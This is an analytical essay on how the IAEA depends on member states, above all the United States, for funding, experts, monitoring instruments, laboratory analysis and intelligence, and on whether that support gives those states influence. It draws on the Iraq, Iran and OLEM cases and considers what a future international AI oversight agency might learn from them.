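# How international inspectorates depend on member states for technical support and intelligence: the IAEA and a future AI agency

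## What an inspectorate needs and what the IAEA has of its own

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, set up in the 1950s in an effort led by the United States. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories into weapons. This second job makes it an inspectorate, an international body that checks whether states or companies keep agreed rules. Its measures for checking, from legal agreements to cameras, are called safeguards. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

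The IAEA supplements its own resources with experts, equipment and laboratory work from a few member states, above all the United States, and with their intelligence when it looks for secret sites. Supporters say inspection would be impossible, or at least much weaker, without this help, while critics say the states that provide it also steer the inspectors. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what inspectors do.

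### Who governs the IAEA

Member states govern the agency through the General Conference and the Board of Governors. All of them, 178 in early 2024, sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each member one vote. Safeguards cases go to the Board, which has only 35 members. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty of 1956, the General Conference elects 22 of the 35 with regional balance in mind, and the other seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the United States Congress, describes the United States as a de facto permanent member of the Board.

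The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, work under a Director General, who answers to the Board. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval. Under the agency's Statute, staff may not seek or take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. The Statute also lets members give the agency services, equipment and facilities.

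### How an inspection works

Most states must accept inspectors because they joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other party to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This agreement covers all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful activities. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) contains the template, which dates from 1972. The five nuclear-weapon states offer selected facilities for inspection under looser arrangements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards on particular items and facilities.

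The inspected state must keep national accounts of its nuclear material, divide its facilities into "material balance areas", and report what enters, leaves and stays in each area. Inspectors then check those reports by counting containers of uranium or plutonium, measuring properties of the contents such as weight and enrichment, and comparing the results with the plant's records.

Nuclear material accounting works like a shop's stocktake. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. Its books should then show 520 kilograms. If a physical count finds 517, the "material unaccounted for" is 3 kilograms. Scales and samples carry errors, so the IAEA must state this figure with its limits of accuracy. If the error is plus or minus five kilograms, the missing three give no ground for suspicion, but if it is plus or minus one, the plant needs to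 explain the difference. The template's aim is timely detection of the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb.

Inspectors cannot be at every plant all year, so they leave seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records movements around it. Inspectors also take samples of the nuclear material and its surroundings. Laboratories examine the environmental samples for traces whose isotopes do not fit the work the state has declared. At headquarters, analysts also study satellite images and open publications. This desk work has grown quickly. An IAEA fact sheet for 2023 lists 3,136 field verifications and 1,768 commercial satellite images. In 2025 the totals were nearly 3,000 verifications and more than 2,800 images.

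Each year the Secretariat draws a conclusion for most states with an agreement in force and reports it to the Board. It no longer draws one for states that hold little nuclear material and still keep the original text of a protocol that suspends some of the usual checks. The IAEA counted 15 such states in its report for 2024. If inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, the Director General passes the finding to the Board, which must call on the state to remedy the breach and must inform the UN Security Council. Under the 1972 template, the Board may go to the Security Council without proof of diversion if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that none has taken place.

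The agency depends throughout on the state it is inspecting. It must make full use of that state's accounts, ask for no more information than it needs, and obtain the state's consent for each inspector. If a state keeps refusing inspectors, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Until 1991 this system covered material that states had declared, and did so fairly well. Iraq showed how much it left out. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. Thome (1992), a former safeguards official who served on the team the agency set up for Iraq after the war, recalled that the agency had no information about the country beyond what it learned on those visits.

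After the war the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, which they soon needed. During the second inspection, in mid-1991, Iraqis carried material away after the Chief Inspector had ordered that nothing be moved, and the inspectors had photographs. According to an IAEA paper for that year's General Conference, they concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation, a method that uses magnets to sort atoms by weight. Much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors had been visiting.

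In November 1991 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament in a written answer that the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities and reported no significant diversion, but that Iraq had nonetheless got round the safeguards (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 November 1991 vol 198 cc524-5W*, 1991). Both could be true because a programme that runs on undeclared material does not appear in the material accounts, so the accounts can still balance.

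The discovery changed the inspectors' task. To check declared material, they work through a finite list of places that the state provides. No such list exists for undeclared sites, so inspectors need leads to decide which of a country's thousands of buildings to visit. Carnegie Endowment's *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (2012) traces the shift that followed, from tallying declared materials towards detecting what states had hidden. Egypt, Iran, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Syria also turned out to have undeclared activities.

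The main legal result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA more information about a state's nuclear work, from uranium mining to waste, and access to more places. An article in the IAEA's own Bulletin argues that if inspectors had held such authority in 1991, Iraq could not have developed most of its hidden activities at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for a site inspectors already knew, but the argument is weaker for a plant in a place they had no reason to visit. By the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, and 47 had only the safeguards agreement.

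The Protocol also allows the IAEA to reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, if it finds no sign of undeclared material or activities. Without a Protocol, the agency can vouch only for the material a state has declared. Reaching the broader conclusion can take years. For 2025 the agency drew it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with a Protocol in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

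The other change was the state-level concept, under which the IAEA plans and judges safeguards for a country as a whole instead of facility by facility, looking at the routes by which that country might reach a weapon. The file on a state may hold its own declarations, inspection results, satellite images, trade data and intelligence from other governments. The approach lets the agency spend less effort on countries that give no cause for concern, but it also requires the Secretariat to judge which countries those are. In 2012 Russia told the Board that the approach was discriminatory.

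### What the agency owns and what it borrows

Any inspectorate needs money, staff, instruments, the means to analyse what the instruments record, and some knowledge of where to look. The IAEA itself has part of what it needs in each of these areas.

| Input | The IAEA's own | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Money and people | A regular budget from compulsory contributions; its corps of inspectors | Voluntary cash and experts from national support programmes |
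| Instruments and analysis | Cameras and seals in the field; its own analytical laboratory | Most research and development; sample analysis by laboratories in member states |
| Knowledge of where to look | Declarations, inspection findings, open sources, purchased satellite images | Intelligence that governments choose to share |

The IAEA's founders intended much of its reliance on member states. Under the Statute, the agency keeps its permanent staff to a minimum and may set up its own facilities when those otherwise available are inadequate or come on unsatisfactory terms. Each member should share information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". Member states have since taken a similar approach to technology. GAO found that they do most of the development themselves because they regard the IAEA as an organisation that applies safeguards, not one that does research.

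The regular budget pays for the core of the work. In 2022 it came to $417.9 million, of which safeguards received $160.6 million. But in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the safeguards department acknowledges that developing and improving its capabilities "depends heavily" on voluntary money and gifts in kind. Its head, Massimo Aparo, calls predictable outside support imperative. The document is an appeal to donors, so the department has a reason to stress its need. Still, inspectors are supposed to be independent of governments and gain little by advertising that they depend on them, and the auditors in Washington reached a similar view.

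### Dependence and capture

An inspectorate depends on a supplier if it could not do its work, or could not do it nearly as well, without what the supplier provides. A supplier has captured the inspectorate if that help lets the supplier decide the outcome of the work. People in Vienna often confuse the two. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account of the 2012 dispute, Russia's intelligence agencies feared that the IAEA could become a tool of the United States and its allies, which had supplied nearly all the intelligence pointing to weapons work in Iran. The share of the intelligence that came from one side does not settle whether the agency had become its tool.

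Four questions help to keep the two apart, whether the supplier provides money, instruments or intelligence. Does the supplier affect which cases the inspectorate opens, when it opens them, how inspectors work, or the verdict? From here on, "agenda" means a supplier's influence on these four things.

A government that hands over photographs of a rival's territory but withholds those of an ally's influences which cases inspectors pursue, even if every photograph is genuine. It can also influence timing by holding photographs until the month before a Board vote. Influence over method is harder to notice. A state that pays to develop one kind of detector and not another affects what inspectors will be able to find ten years later, perhaps without meaning to. Influence over the verdict matters most, and the test for it is whether the Secretariat would have reached a different finding if the supplier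 had wanted one.

An inspectorate may rely on a member state to choose a site but not to establish what happened there. A state's tip may send inspectors to a building, for example, and samples they take themselves may then show what went on inside. The reverse could also happen, if inspectors picked a site on their own and then had to rely on a state's documents to explain it.

The four questions concern the influence a state gains by supplying the inspectorate, which is much harder to see than its power on the Board. The United States is the largest voluntary contributor to safeguards and, in practice, always a Board member, so it also has a say when the Board decides whether a state has complied. That power comes from the Statute, and other governments can see it and outvote it.

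### The comparison with an AI agency

By 2023 researchers were proposing international institutions that would set standards for advanced AI, monitor compliance and detect unauthorised development. The IAEA is an obvious precedent, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) makes it the first of five case studies. Like nuclear technology, AI has civilian and military uses, and states already let IAEA inspectors check which use they are making of nuclear technology. In return, the IAEA helps members with peaceful uses, and its Board guarantees a place to the technically advanced countries without shutting out the rest. The paper's five main lessons concern verification powers, the distribution of seats, secrecy, technical change and incentives to join. None concerns who supplies the inspectors' tools or leads. Yet in the paper's own account of Iran, the first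 lead came from outside the agency, when an Iranian opposition group exposed the secret programme in 2002 and the inspectors followed.

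## Money and staff from national support programmes

In 1977 the United States set up the first support programme, a standing arrangement through which a member state gives the IAEA's safeguards department money, experts, equipment or research. The agency had conceded that it needed new equipment and techniques to address weaknesses in safeguards. It accepted its members' view that they should do the research, rather than asking for a research arm of its own, and GAO traces the support programmes to that decision.

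The bargain probably also suited the United States, which already employed people who knew how to measure uranium and plutonium, some of them at its weapons laboratories. Paying them to work on safeguards kept the skills and the choice of projects at home. Budget policy later made the arrangement hard to undo, because the IAEA could hardly have afforded to build research laboratories of its own. In 1985 the United Nations adopted a policy of "zero real growth", under which budgets rise only to match inflation, and the IAEA has mostly kept to it. Members have allowed a few exceptions, such as a 10 per cent increase agreed in 2003 and spread over several years.

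Twenty-three countries and the European Commission had support programmes by January 2024. They give cash or goods and services as extrabudgetary contributions, which come on top of a member's compulsory share of the regular budget. Australia's programme analyses environmental samples in two laboratories, and Germany's trains inspectors for work at uranium enrichment plants. On *Member States Support Programmes*, a web page for prospective donors, the IAEA credits the programmes with more than 90 training courses a year for its safeguards staff and with the upkeep of 16 pieces of specialised software.

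### From a list of needs to a finished instrument

Requests start with the IAEA's safeguards department in Vienna, which uses its appeal to donors to rank the capabilities for which it wants outside support. Every two years it also issues a more detailed programme that breaks these needs into plans, each with a goal, a set of activities and the help it wants from member states.

Staff then turn the plans into specific requests, which the agency calls tasks. One task was to assess radio tags that can track objects inside a nuclear facility and might spare inspectors a trip into hazardous areas. Before approaching a donor, officials consider the country's interests and priorities and what it can afford. They may also say which programme they would like to take the task and, in the American case, which laboratory.

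In Washington, the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support decides whether to accept the task and approves the money. The Department of Energy chairs the subgroup, which also includes the State Department, the Department of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An office at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, then manages the work from day to day. According to the laboratory's *U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards*, the work is done by national laboratories, private companies, consultants on short assignments, and experts based at the agency's headquarters in Vienna, among others.

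A system for checking uranium cylinders went through all these steps, though in a different order. In 2007 the IAEA proposed developing equipment that could verify the cylinders without an inspector present. Two American laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Los Alamos, worked out new methods of analysis, paid for from their directors' discretionary funds and by a Department of Energy nonproliferation office. IAEA staff saw the results and formally requested a prototype in 2013. Pacific Northwest delivered it in February 2022.

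The IAEA identified the need in this case, and the Americans found the method. American laboratories had already done the early research when the formal request reached the committee in Washington. Doing the research first reduces the risk of commissioning a device that proves impossible, but it favours countries with large laboratories. Agency staff can ask for a promising technique to be developed further only if some government or laboratory has already paid to find out that it is promising.

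### The American share in 2022

GAO assembled figures for 2022 from the IAEA's annual report and from State Department records. The percentages here follow from them by simple division.

| 2022 | United States | All members | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $105.0 million | $417.9 million | 25% |
| Voluntary cash, all IAEA programmes | $89.8 million | $118.5 million | about 76% |
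| Voluntary cash, safeguards only | $17.6 million | $27.4 million | about 64% |
| Active support tasks | 105 | 410 | 26% |

The two shares of voluntary cash are rough because the sums come from different accounts. The American $17.6 million comes from the State Department's pledge letter and related records, while the $27.4 million comes from the IAEA's annual report. The agency may record a pledge in a different year from the one it was made for, so the $17.6 million may not all be included in the $27.4 million. The United States very probably gave more voluntary cash for safeguards than all other members together, but the 64 per cent figure is only an estimate.

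The cash figures also omit goods and services. The United States gave safeguards another $13.1 million in this form. Other countries gave similar help, but only some of them put a price on it, and GAO could not estimate the total. The American share of total support is therefore unknown, and the table understates the contributions of countries that mostly lend laboratories or trainers.

The count of tasks gives a better idea of who else takes part. The European Commission had the most after the United States, with 35, followed by France with 29, the United Kingdom with 28, Japan with 26 and Germany with 24. Russia had accepted 12 and China 3. Russia, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa together accounted for 37 of the 410 tasks, or 9 per cent. Tasks differ greatly in size, so these numbers measure participation better than effort. Still, a Russian or Chinese official who looks at the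 list will see that the United States, Europe and their partners do most of the work. Russia and China could partly remedy this by offering to do more, though the IAEA also decides what to ask of whom.

The largest American sum for safeguards in fiscal year 2022 was $103.4 million, which the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration set aside for indirect support rather than giving it to the IAEA. Some of it paid for training other countries and advising American reactor companies on designing plants that inspectors can monitor. About $35.8 million, more than the IAEA received in voluntary safeguards cash from all its members, went to research, mostly at national laboratories. The IAEA did not commission this research, but the laboratories aim it at the IAEA's present or future needs.

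### Experts on loan and the pay of inspectors

Voluntary cash contributions paid the salaries of 59 people in the safeguards department in 2022. Of these, 35 were cost-free experts, specialists whom a member state fully or partly pays because the agency lacks their skill or cannot afford it. They are called cost-free because the regular budget does not pay for them, and their postings last one to seven years. The other 24 were junior professional officers, who are early in their careers, usually stay for two years and work under a senior member of staff. Both groups worked across the department, including on training, nuclear fuel cycle analysis and data evaluation.

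The arrangement gives the IAEA skills that it could not otherwise hire. Donors also benefit, because the people they send return home knowing how the inspectorate works. On its page for donors, the agency advertises the "development of a Member State's competencies" through these placements.

The danger to the agency's independence is easy to overstate, because the 59 experts supplied by donors are a small part of a department of several hundred, and the Statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments. If donors do have influence through these experts, it is likely to be on the choice of methods. Someone who has spent ten years at an American laboratory will probably think first of the techniques used there, without being told to. This influence is likely to be strongest where the agency has nobody of its own who knows enough to disagree. None of this is evidence that a donor's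 expert has ever changed a finding.

The IAEA pays inspectors' salaries and field costs only from its regular budget. IAEA officials told GAO that this is because governments do not guarantee voluntary contributions, so the agency cannot rely on them for its core work. The rule also stops a government from paying for additional inspectors to watch a rival. One American contribution fits the rule a little awkwardly. In 2022 the United States gave $0.75 million towards the IAEA's expenses for applying safeguards at Department of Energy sites, which helped pay for checks on the United States itself.

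Because of the rule, a tight regular budget limits the number of inspectors, however generous the donors are. IAEA officials estimated that inflation had cut the agency's purchasing power by 11 per cent between July 2021 and October 2022. Eleven per cent of the $160.6 million that safeguards received from the regular budget is about $17.7 million, almost exactly what the United States gave the department in cash that year. The agency calculated that it needed a 9.9 per cent adjustment for 2023 to keep pace with prices, but its members approved 4.9 per cent.

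### Late payment as leverage

A government can end its support programme at any time, and the IAEA lists "No annual commitments" among the benefits for donors. If the United States ended its programme, inspectors would still have their salaries, but about a quarter of the tasks under way would lose their sponsor. In 2025 and 2026, however, the funding problems came from compulsory contributions, which are supposed to be reliable.

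According to an IAEA paper on contributions for 2026, members' contributions are due in full on the first day of the year, or within 30 days of the Director General's request if that is later. In the same paper, the agency urged members to say by 1 January when they would pay, so that it could forecast its cash. But the penalty for paying late is light, since a member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears.

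Late payment had already hurt the agency before 2025. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reports that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told governors in 2023 that he did not know whether he could pay salaries in a month's time. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that the agency was seriously short of cash, and the EU (2025) pointed out that all EU members had paid in full. By June 2026 the position was worse. The EU's statement to the Board that month, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), repeated Grossi's warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the agency's members had not yet paid, including some of those that owe the most.

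Those are chiefly the United States and China. John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two earlier Directors General, put the two countries' combined share at 45 per cent of the annual budget, or roughly $250 million, in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, September 2026). If every other member paid on 1 January and these two paid nothing, the agency would have 55 per cent of a year's money, which would last until about 20 July. The Secretariat has proposed a larger cash reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports the idea. With that reserve, the money would last until about 19 August.

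The deadline passed without a shutdown. When members gathered for the General Conference in September 2026, inspectors were still visiting Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. But Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing, with the two largest contributors still paying late, and they do not say what money kept the agency running after August. The United States also owed money to the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. In November the inspectorate's new head reported that it lacked a quarter of its annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid in full, and planned to pause operations in December (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters).

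Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" and warn that they risk influencing the IAEA's programmes and priorities. The warning is easier to accept than the accusation, because bullying implies a demand and they do not mention one. The United Nations faced the same problem at the same time. According to *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, the UN's record of a budget committee meeting, its top management official said its cash would last only until mid-August. The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) reports that the United States then owed the UN about $2 billion from earlier years and was withholding money partly for ideological reasons, while China owed about $430 million for the current year. A government that is behind with its payments to several organisations is probably not trying to change one inspectorate's findings.

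The United States and China, the two late payers, also want different things from the IAEA. On Iran, the most contentious case, Western governments on the Board tend to stress where Tehran fails to cooperate, while China and Russia tend to stress where it does. If late payment gave the two countries influence over the IAEA's conclusions, they would be using it for opposite ends.

Even so, a state can gain leverage without making a threat. When cash is short, managers have to postpone or drop some planned work, and a state that can end the shortage with one transfer is in a strong position if it ever asks for something. A friendly donor cannot cover the gap in inspectors' pay, because voluntary money may not pay for inspections. This rule keeps donors away from the inspectors, but it also leaves the inspectors dependent on dues, and two governments owe nearly half of those.

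### American money and the state-level concept

Tariq Rauf, who once headed the IAEA's office for verification and security policy coordination, believes that American money has influenced how the agency inspects. He told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that much of the momentum behind the state-level concept came from the United States, and that US nuclear weapons laboratories had funded related initiatives. He said this and the quarrel over intelligence helped draw the concept into the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. The PIR Center, a Russian research institute, published the interview. Rauf sits on its advisory board, which is a reason for some care, but he also knows the agency from the inside.

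Rauf names no laboratory, project or sum, but other evidence makes the claim plausible. In 2013 GAO complained that the IAEA had neither clearly defined the state-level concept nor worked out what it would cost. GAO closed its recommendations in 2016, once the IAEA had supplied a definition and the State Department had identified where the concept needed American support. So the United States government set out to help develop it. The American support programme can also pay for such work, since it sponsors studies of safeguards systems and procedures as well as equipment.

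Defenders of the system can answer that the IAEA writes the list of requests and donors respond to it. The American accounts for 2022 largely support this. Of the $17.6 million given in cash, $13.5 million went to the fund for formal requests from the agency. Rauf also describes a process in which the Secretariat proposes changes in method and all member states can comment. Members used that power during about eighteen months of negotiations on the Additional Protocol, when they refused the agency some of the authority it wanted.

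The agency chooses what to ask for, but donors choose which requests to meet. Agency officials consider a donor's interests before they send a request, so a need that no donor cares about may never become a task. The 410 tasks that GAO counted are those that some programme had accepted, so the figure excludes requests that donors turned down and any that the agency chose not to make. In 2022, the United States spent about $35.8 million on research it carried out on its own initiative, roughly twice the cash and in-kind support it provided through the fund for formal requests.

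Another difficulty for Rauf's claim is that the agency had its own reasons to want the state-level concept. One was its failure to detect Iraq's secret programme, and another was money. Rauf himself reports that the Secretariat argued around 2005 that integrated safeguards, the forerunner of the concept, could reduce the amount of work in the field. GAO found that the agency still values the concept as a way to make the most of a limited budget.

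The IAEA's regular budget was limited because its large contributors wanted it to be. Carlson and Tilemann describe how the main Western contributors, who consulted one another in the Geneva Group, began to press for zero growth across the UN system in the 1980s. Governments then paid voluntarily for the programmes they thought vital. A government that holds down the regular budget and pays for selected extras can influence what the agency can afford to do, without improper contact with any inspector. This gives it more influence than a grant to a laboratory would.

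American support probably made the state-level concept arrive sooner and in better working order than it otherwise would have, but the pressure to adopt something like it came from Iraq and from the budget. The support influenced the inspectorate's methods, and it could also affect which cases the inspectorate opens, because the concept helps determine how much scrutiny each country receives. To show that American money had biased the system against US rivals, a critic would need to find countries that received more scrutiny than their nuclear activities warranted and trace the excess to work the United States had paid for, and Rauf does not attempt this.

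## Instruments and laboratory work supplied by member states

In mid-2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items of its own equipment in use at headquarters and in 59 states, and had paid more than €259 million for them, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). But member states do most of the development, so inspectors often depend on devices that outside engineers designed. The builders and testers of one such device, a monitor for uranium enrichment plants, have described how it got from the laboratory into a plant.

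### From a stated need to a pipe at Natanz

An enrichment plant feeds uranium, as a gas, through rows of centrifuges that raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and uranium at 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched and could in principle be used in a weapon. In June 2006 IAEA planners listed three things that inspectors at such a plant must detect in time: removal of uranium from the declared flow, undeclared production of extra low-enriched uranium, and enrichment above the declared level. *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, starts from that list. At the time inspectors measured enrichment by taking samples, and results could take three weeks or longer, mostly because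 the samples had to be shipped to Austria.

American laboratories already had part of an answer. According to NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), a post by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, engineers first developed the monitor for an agreement between the United States and Russia on diluting highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, with help from Pacific Northwest, produced the version for the IAEA. It fits around a pipe and needs no radioactive source. A detector counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off at one particular energy, and sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, which together give its density. In simplified form, the calculation is:

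enrichment = constant × gamma count × temperature ÷ pressure

The gamma count gives the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, and the density gives the total amount of uranium. Dividing the first by the second gives the enrichment continuously, with no need to ship samples.

The Americans tested prototypes of the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) in working enrichment plants. The IAEA then built sturdier units from them and added its standard protection for hardware and data (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016, *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*). James Ely, a physicist on leave from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, joined the agency in 2013 for a three-year assignment and led the team that evaluated the Oak Ridge prototype and took it into limited production.

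The monitor came into use because of the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. The IAEA already had plans for such a device, and with member states' support it sped up the work to meet the deal's requirements. In January 2016 it installed the first monitors at Iran's Natanz plant, where they stayed until Iran removed the deal's monitoring equipment in 2022. The donors influenced the method and the timing, but Iran had accepted the limit the device checked, and Russia and China were also parties to the deal.

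Ely led the evaluation of the monitor although he came from a laboratory that had helped to develop it, which shows how few people there are to choose from. He acknowledges the monitor's main weakness, that uranium deposits inside the pipe give off the same gamma rays as the gas and make the result less certain. In PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), he presents a successor that his team at Pacific Northwest built to measure gas and deposits separately. The team took it to an IAEA centre in Britain for testing, and he hopes the agency will adopt it, though an independent opinion of it would have to come from outside his laboratory.

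### How inspectors authenticate a device

Authentication means making sure that data come from the right instrument and that nobody has altered or replaced them on the way. The plant's operator has an obvious motive to interfere. At Natanz the IAEA therefore enclosed the monitor's parts in sealed boxes joined by special tubing, used a paint that reveals tampering, and encrypted the data. Current surveillance cameras similarly sign each picture digitally inside a protected housing, so that an inspector can detect a substituted image.

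These measures protect a signal only once the agency takes control of it. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a Pacific Northwest paper, reports that the monitor's designers assumed the pressure reading would come from a sensor shared with the plant's operator. Under the monitor's formula, if that sensor overstated the pressure by a quarter, gas enriched to 4.6 per cent would appear as about 3.7 per cent. Passing off 20 per cent material as 3.67 per cent would take a pressure reading more than five times the true value, which ought to stand out. So the shared sensor leaves room for modest cheating, but much less for the most serious kind. The IAEA still asked for a way to measure the density independently, and Pacific Northwest looked into using sound.

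The inspected side sometimes supplies the equipment. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA received surveillance cameras from state or regional safeguards authorities, which keep the accounts the agency checks. Inspectors and authorities use the cameras jointly, so a plant does not need two sets, but the agency has to authenticate its own copy of the data.

Seals do not protect against the supplier, whose engineers had the design before the device was sealed. The IAEA's main defence at this stage is its approval process, which tests a device's safety, vulnerability, reliability and performance, according to Stern and Pepper (2013), two specialists at Brookhaven. The state where the device will operate must also approve its use. But the skills for such tests are also concentrated in a few places. Stern and Pepper name Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, as the one in the US network with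 expertise in finding vulnerabilities. They do not claim that Sandia vets American devices for the agency, but a small inspectorate that wanted a second opinion might well end up asking the country that supplied the device.

Separate measurements protect against a faulty or rigged monitor better than any inspection of its circuits. The IAEA planned to go on taking some samples at Natanz and analysing them in its own laboratories, which give more precise results than the monitor. If the monitor read low, its readings would disagree with those samples. But the agency expected the monitor to save money by reducing the need for samples, and taking fewer samples would also mean checking the monitor less often.

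A supplier has misused inspectors' equipment at least once, though not the IAEA's. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden equipment for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military in the relay system that a separate UN inspectorate in Iraq used to transmit pictures from its cameras. American intelligence had not told the inspectorate. Nobody showed that the eavesdropping changed an inspection result, but it gave inspected states a reason to examine donated equipment more closely.

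### From a cotton swipe to an isotope result

Environmental sampling is harder to fool than a monitor because it relies on traces that a state may not know it has left. The idea came from Iraq in the early 1990s, when inspectors could not take ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear site. They wiped the wreckage with cotton towels instead and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The IAEA's Board approved the technique in 1995, and sampling began in January 1996. According to Stern and Pepper, American-funded field trials and training helped the agency start quickly.

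Inspectors carry a sealed kit for environmental sampling. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski's *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* describes the standard version, which held seven individually bagged cotton swipes, two pairs of clean-room gloves, extra bags and a form, all under an identification number. One item is a control swipe, used to show whether contamination came from the kit or the handling instead of the plant. Inspectors wipe surfaces where traces are likely to collect, bag each swipe twice and send the kit to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

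IAEA staff screen every swipe for radioactivity and replace its label with a code, so that analysts do not know which country or site it came from. They then distribute the samples among the agency's own clean laboratory and the Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of IAEA-approved laboratories in member states. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes how staff add quality-control samples that look like any others to the batches. According to The Fiji Times, they also split samples by sending duplicates to laboratories in different countries. Because a kit holds several swipes from the same place, staff do not have to cut one up.

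Laboratories can analyse a swipe in bulk, which gives the average composition of all the uranium on it, or particle by particle. If a swipe carries 99 particles of natural uranium and one, of the same size, enriched to 90 per cent, the average is about 1.6 per cent, which looks like slightly enriched uranium. An instrument that measures single particles can detect the one enriched to 90 per cent. The agency brought its most powerful machine for this into service at Seibersdorf in 2011, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has a laboratory built around the same kind of instrument. The results go back to the safeguards department, whose analysts compare them with what the site's declared work should have left behind.

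The IAEA itself analyses almost all nuclear material samples, which are taken from declared stocks to check the accounts. Its laboratories at Seibersdorf have capacity for no more than 20 per cent of environmental samples, and laboratories in member states analyse the rest, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. The IAEA (2012) counted about 600 nuclear material samples and over 400 environmental samples a year. If the 20 per cent limit applied to 400 environmental samples, the agency would fully analyse around 80 a year and member states' laboratories about 320, though the two figures come from different documents and perhaps different years.

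The network began environmental work with laboratories in four states. By mid-2025 it had 26 laboratories for both kinds of sample, in 13 countries, including Russia and China, and the European Commission. GAO lists seven American members, six of which belong to the Department of Energy. The seventh is the Air Force Technical Applications Center, whose main work is detecting other countries' nuclear tests. The United States valued its 2022 analysis of environmental samples at $4.5 million, all of it provided in kind.

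The Air Force centre is the member laboratory most likely to make an inspected state uneasy. It has the skills because its job is to monitor foreign nuclear programmes, and it works for one of the governments that most want to know what the samples contain. Coding the samples helps, but an analyst who knows what a particular country's uranium looks like, and who reads in the news where inspectors have been, might still guess where a swipe came from. American laboratories also store results in their own database before the IAEA reviews them, according to *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*. A government could learn something from this arrangement without altering any results.

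### The particles found in Iran in 2003

In 2003, swipe samples from Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had never declared. Inspectors also wanted to sample a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran, where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. Iran refused until August, and by then it had refurbished the building, but samples taken there still contained highly enriched uranium particles.

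Either Iran had enriched the uranium itself, which would mean it had a hidden plant or hidden material, or the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment. Iran now told the agency that the particles had come on centrifuge parts bought through foreign middlemen, although it had earlier described its centrifuge programme as home-grown. The parts came from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme.

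Isotope analysis alone could not decide between the two. It can establish that a particle is, say, 54 per cent uranium-235, but not which country it came from. The agency needed to compare the particles with samples from centrifuge parts known to come from Pakistan, the suspected source. Because Pakistan was outside the NPT, it had no obligation to let inspectors swipe its enrichment equipment. After long negotiations, it sent old components to the agency in 2005, and inspectors took samples from them. That August, The Washington Post reported that scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia had reviewed the data together. In September, the Director General told the Board that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched particles came from. He could not yet explain all of the contamination, in particular the low-enriched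 particles.

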